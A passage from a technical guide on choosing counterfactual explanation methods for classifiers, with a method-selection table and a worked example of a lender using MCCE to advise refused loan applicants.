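A data set of a few hundred records is seldom large enough to fit a neural network that models the dependence among many features. Rules written by an expert need no data, and estimating a covariance matrix takes less data than training an autoencoder. MCCE's decision trees can also work with little data, though with 100 records they will miss many relations between features.

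For features with many categories, decision trees, genetic search, integer programs and logical rules choose categories directly, which avoids the rounding problems of gradient methods but does not guarantee a feasible result. When Iakovets and colleagues let a random search change features freely, it reached the wanted decision for 78 per cent of people, but only 3 per cent of its answers satisfied the rules that PACE enforces.

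**Classifiers without gradients.** The usual versions of REVISE, PPCEF and ECCCo need gradients from the classifier, so they don't work directly with tree ensembles. Even a method that accepts any classifier may perform poorly with a tree ensemble. In the study of mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, which used a tree ensemble, the prototype-based method found valid counterfactuals for only 42 to 50 per cent of test cases, depending on the data set.

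If training a generator takes an hour and searching for each applicant's counterfactual separately takes ten seconds, training saves time after 360 applicants. This comparison changes if the bank updates its classifier often, because a generator trained on the old classifier's decisions then needs retraining, while an autoencoder fitted only to the records can stay the same.

### From purpose to method

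The table starts from the purpose, because the same constraint can lead to different choices for an auditor and an adviser.

| Purpose | Main constraint | Class of method | Possible methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find faults in a classifier | access to its trees | independence-based, algorithmic | OCEAN without its plausibility constraint, Counterfactual Maps |
| Find faults in a classifier | only its decisions are available | independence-based, algorithmic | Growing Spheres, genetic search |
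| Check whether an error in a file mattered | the other entries are correct | independence-based, algorithmic | change the disputed entry alone |
| Help someone learn how a classifier responds | the person has little prior knowledge | independence-based, algorithmic | any method that finds the closest counterfactual |
| Show staff a comparable approved case | staff may see customer records | dependence-based, algorithmic | nearest unlike neighbour, FACE |
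| Advise applicants | few records, but well-understood features | dependence-based, algorithmic | PACE with rules that link features, DACE for suitable classifiers |
| Advise applicants | thousands of records, no gradients | dependence-based, model-based | MCCE, C-CHVAE |
| Advise applicants | thousands of records, gradients available | dependence-based, model-based | PPCEF for numerical features, REVISE |
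| Advise very many applicants quickly | the classifier seldom changes | dependence-based, model-based | DiCoFlex, VCNet |
| Predict the effects of an action | a trustworthy causal model | causality-based | search for the cheapest action |

Someone with two purposes may need a different method for each. The last row also applies to any advice about actions, since a correlation doesn't show how a raise will affect an applicant's other features.

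### A lender with 10,000 records

A lender, for example, has 10,000 past applications and a tree-ensemble classifier, and it must advise the people it refuses. Counterfactuals used as advice should be plausible. The classifier has no gradients, which rules out PPCEF and the usual form of REVISE. Returning real records would expose customers, and few approved applicants would share a given applicant's age and sex. The suitable methods in the table are therefore MCCE and C-CHVAE. MCCE is the simpler choice because its decision trees handle categorical features directly and are quick to fit.

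The lender could proceed as follows:

1. **Audit the classifier.** Run an exact search for the closest counterfactuals of a few hundred refused applicants and read the strangest ones. If short job histories lead to approval, repair the classifier before advising anyone.
2. **Fit the data model.** Use 8,000 applications and keep 2,000 for testing plausibility. Include refused applications, because MCCE learns from the classifier's decisions and doesn't need to know who repaid.
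3. **Draw candidates.** For each refused applicant, keep age and sex fixed and draw 1,000 records with the decision set to "approved". Discard any that the classifier refuses or that nearly copy a customer.
4. **Remove unusual records before minimising cost.** MCCE's own filter doesn't check for them, but an isolation forest can.
5. **Offer a choice.** Keep two or three low-cost candidates that change different things, and ask the applicant which changes she could make.

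Suppose the tree ensemble has learned roughly the same boundary as the two-feature lender, without the fault. The refused applicant earns £30,000 after six years in the job. If the lender uses step 4 to keep only candidates at least as typical as the median applicant, about 250 of 1,000 approved draws remain. The closest of these would again be near £43,200 after almost seven years in the job. Without step 4, MCCE would return an income close to £45,000 and leave her time in the job unchanged.

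She might reasonably prefer either, since the first requires £1,800 less income but almost another year with the same employer. The lender can offer both, with a warning not to change employer before reapplying.

The lender should also tell applicants how long its advice will remain valid. In simulations where applicants competed for a favourable outcome over time, *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) found that recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions. The lender could promise to apply the current classifier to anyone who meets the conditions in the advice within, say, 18 months. Without such a promise, an applicant could spend a year following the advice and then be rejected by a new classifier.

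Some applicants will have no suitable candidates among the 1,000 draws. Drawing more may help. If it doesn't, an exact search can establish whether the classifier would approve any record the applicant could reach within her stated limits. If no such record exists, the lender should tell her so and offer a review by a person.
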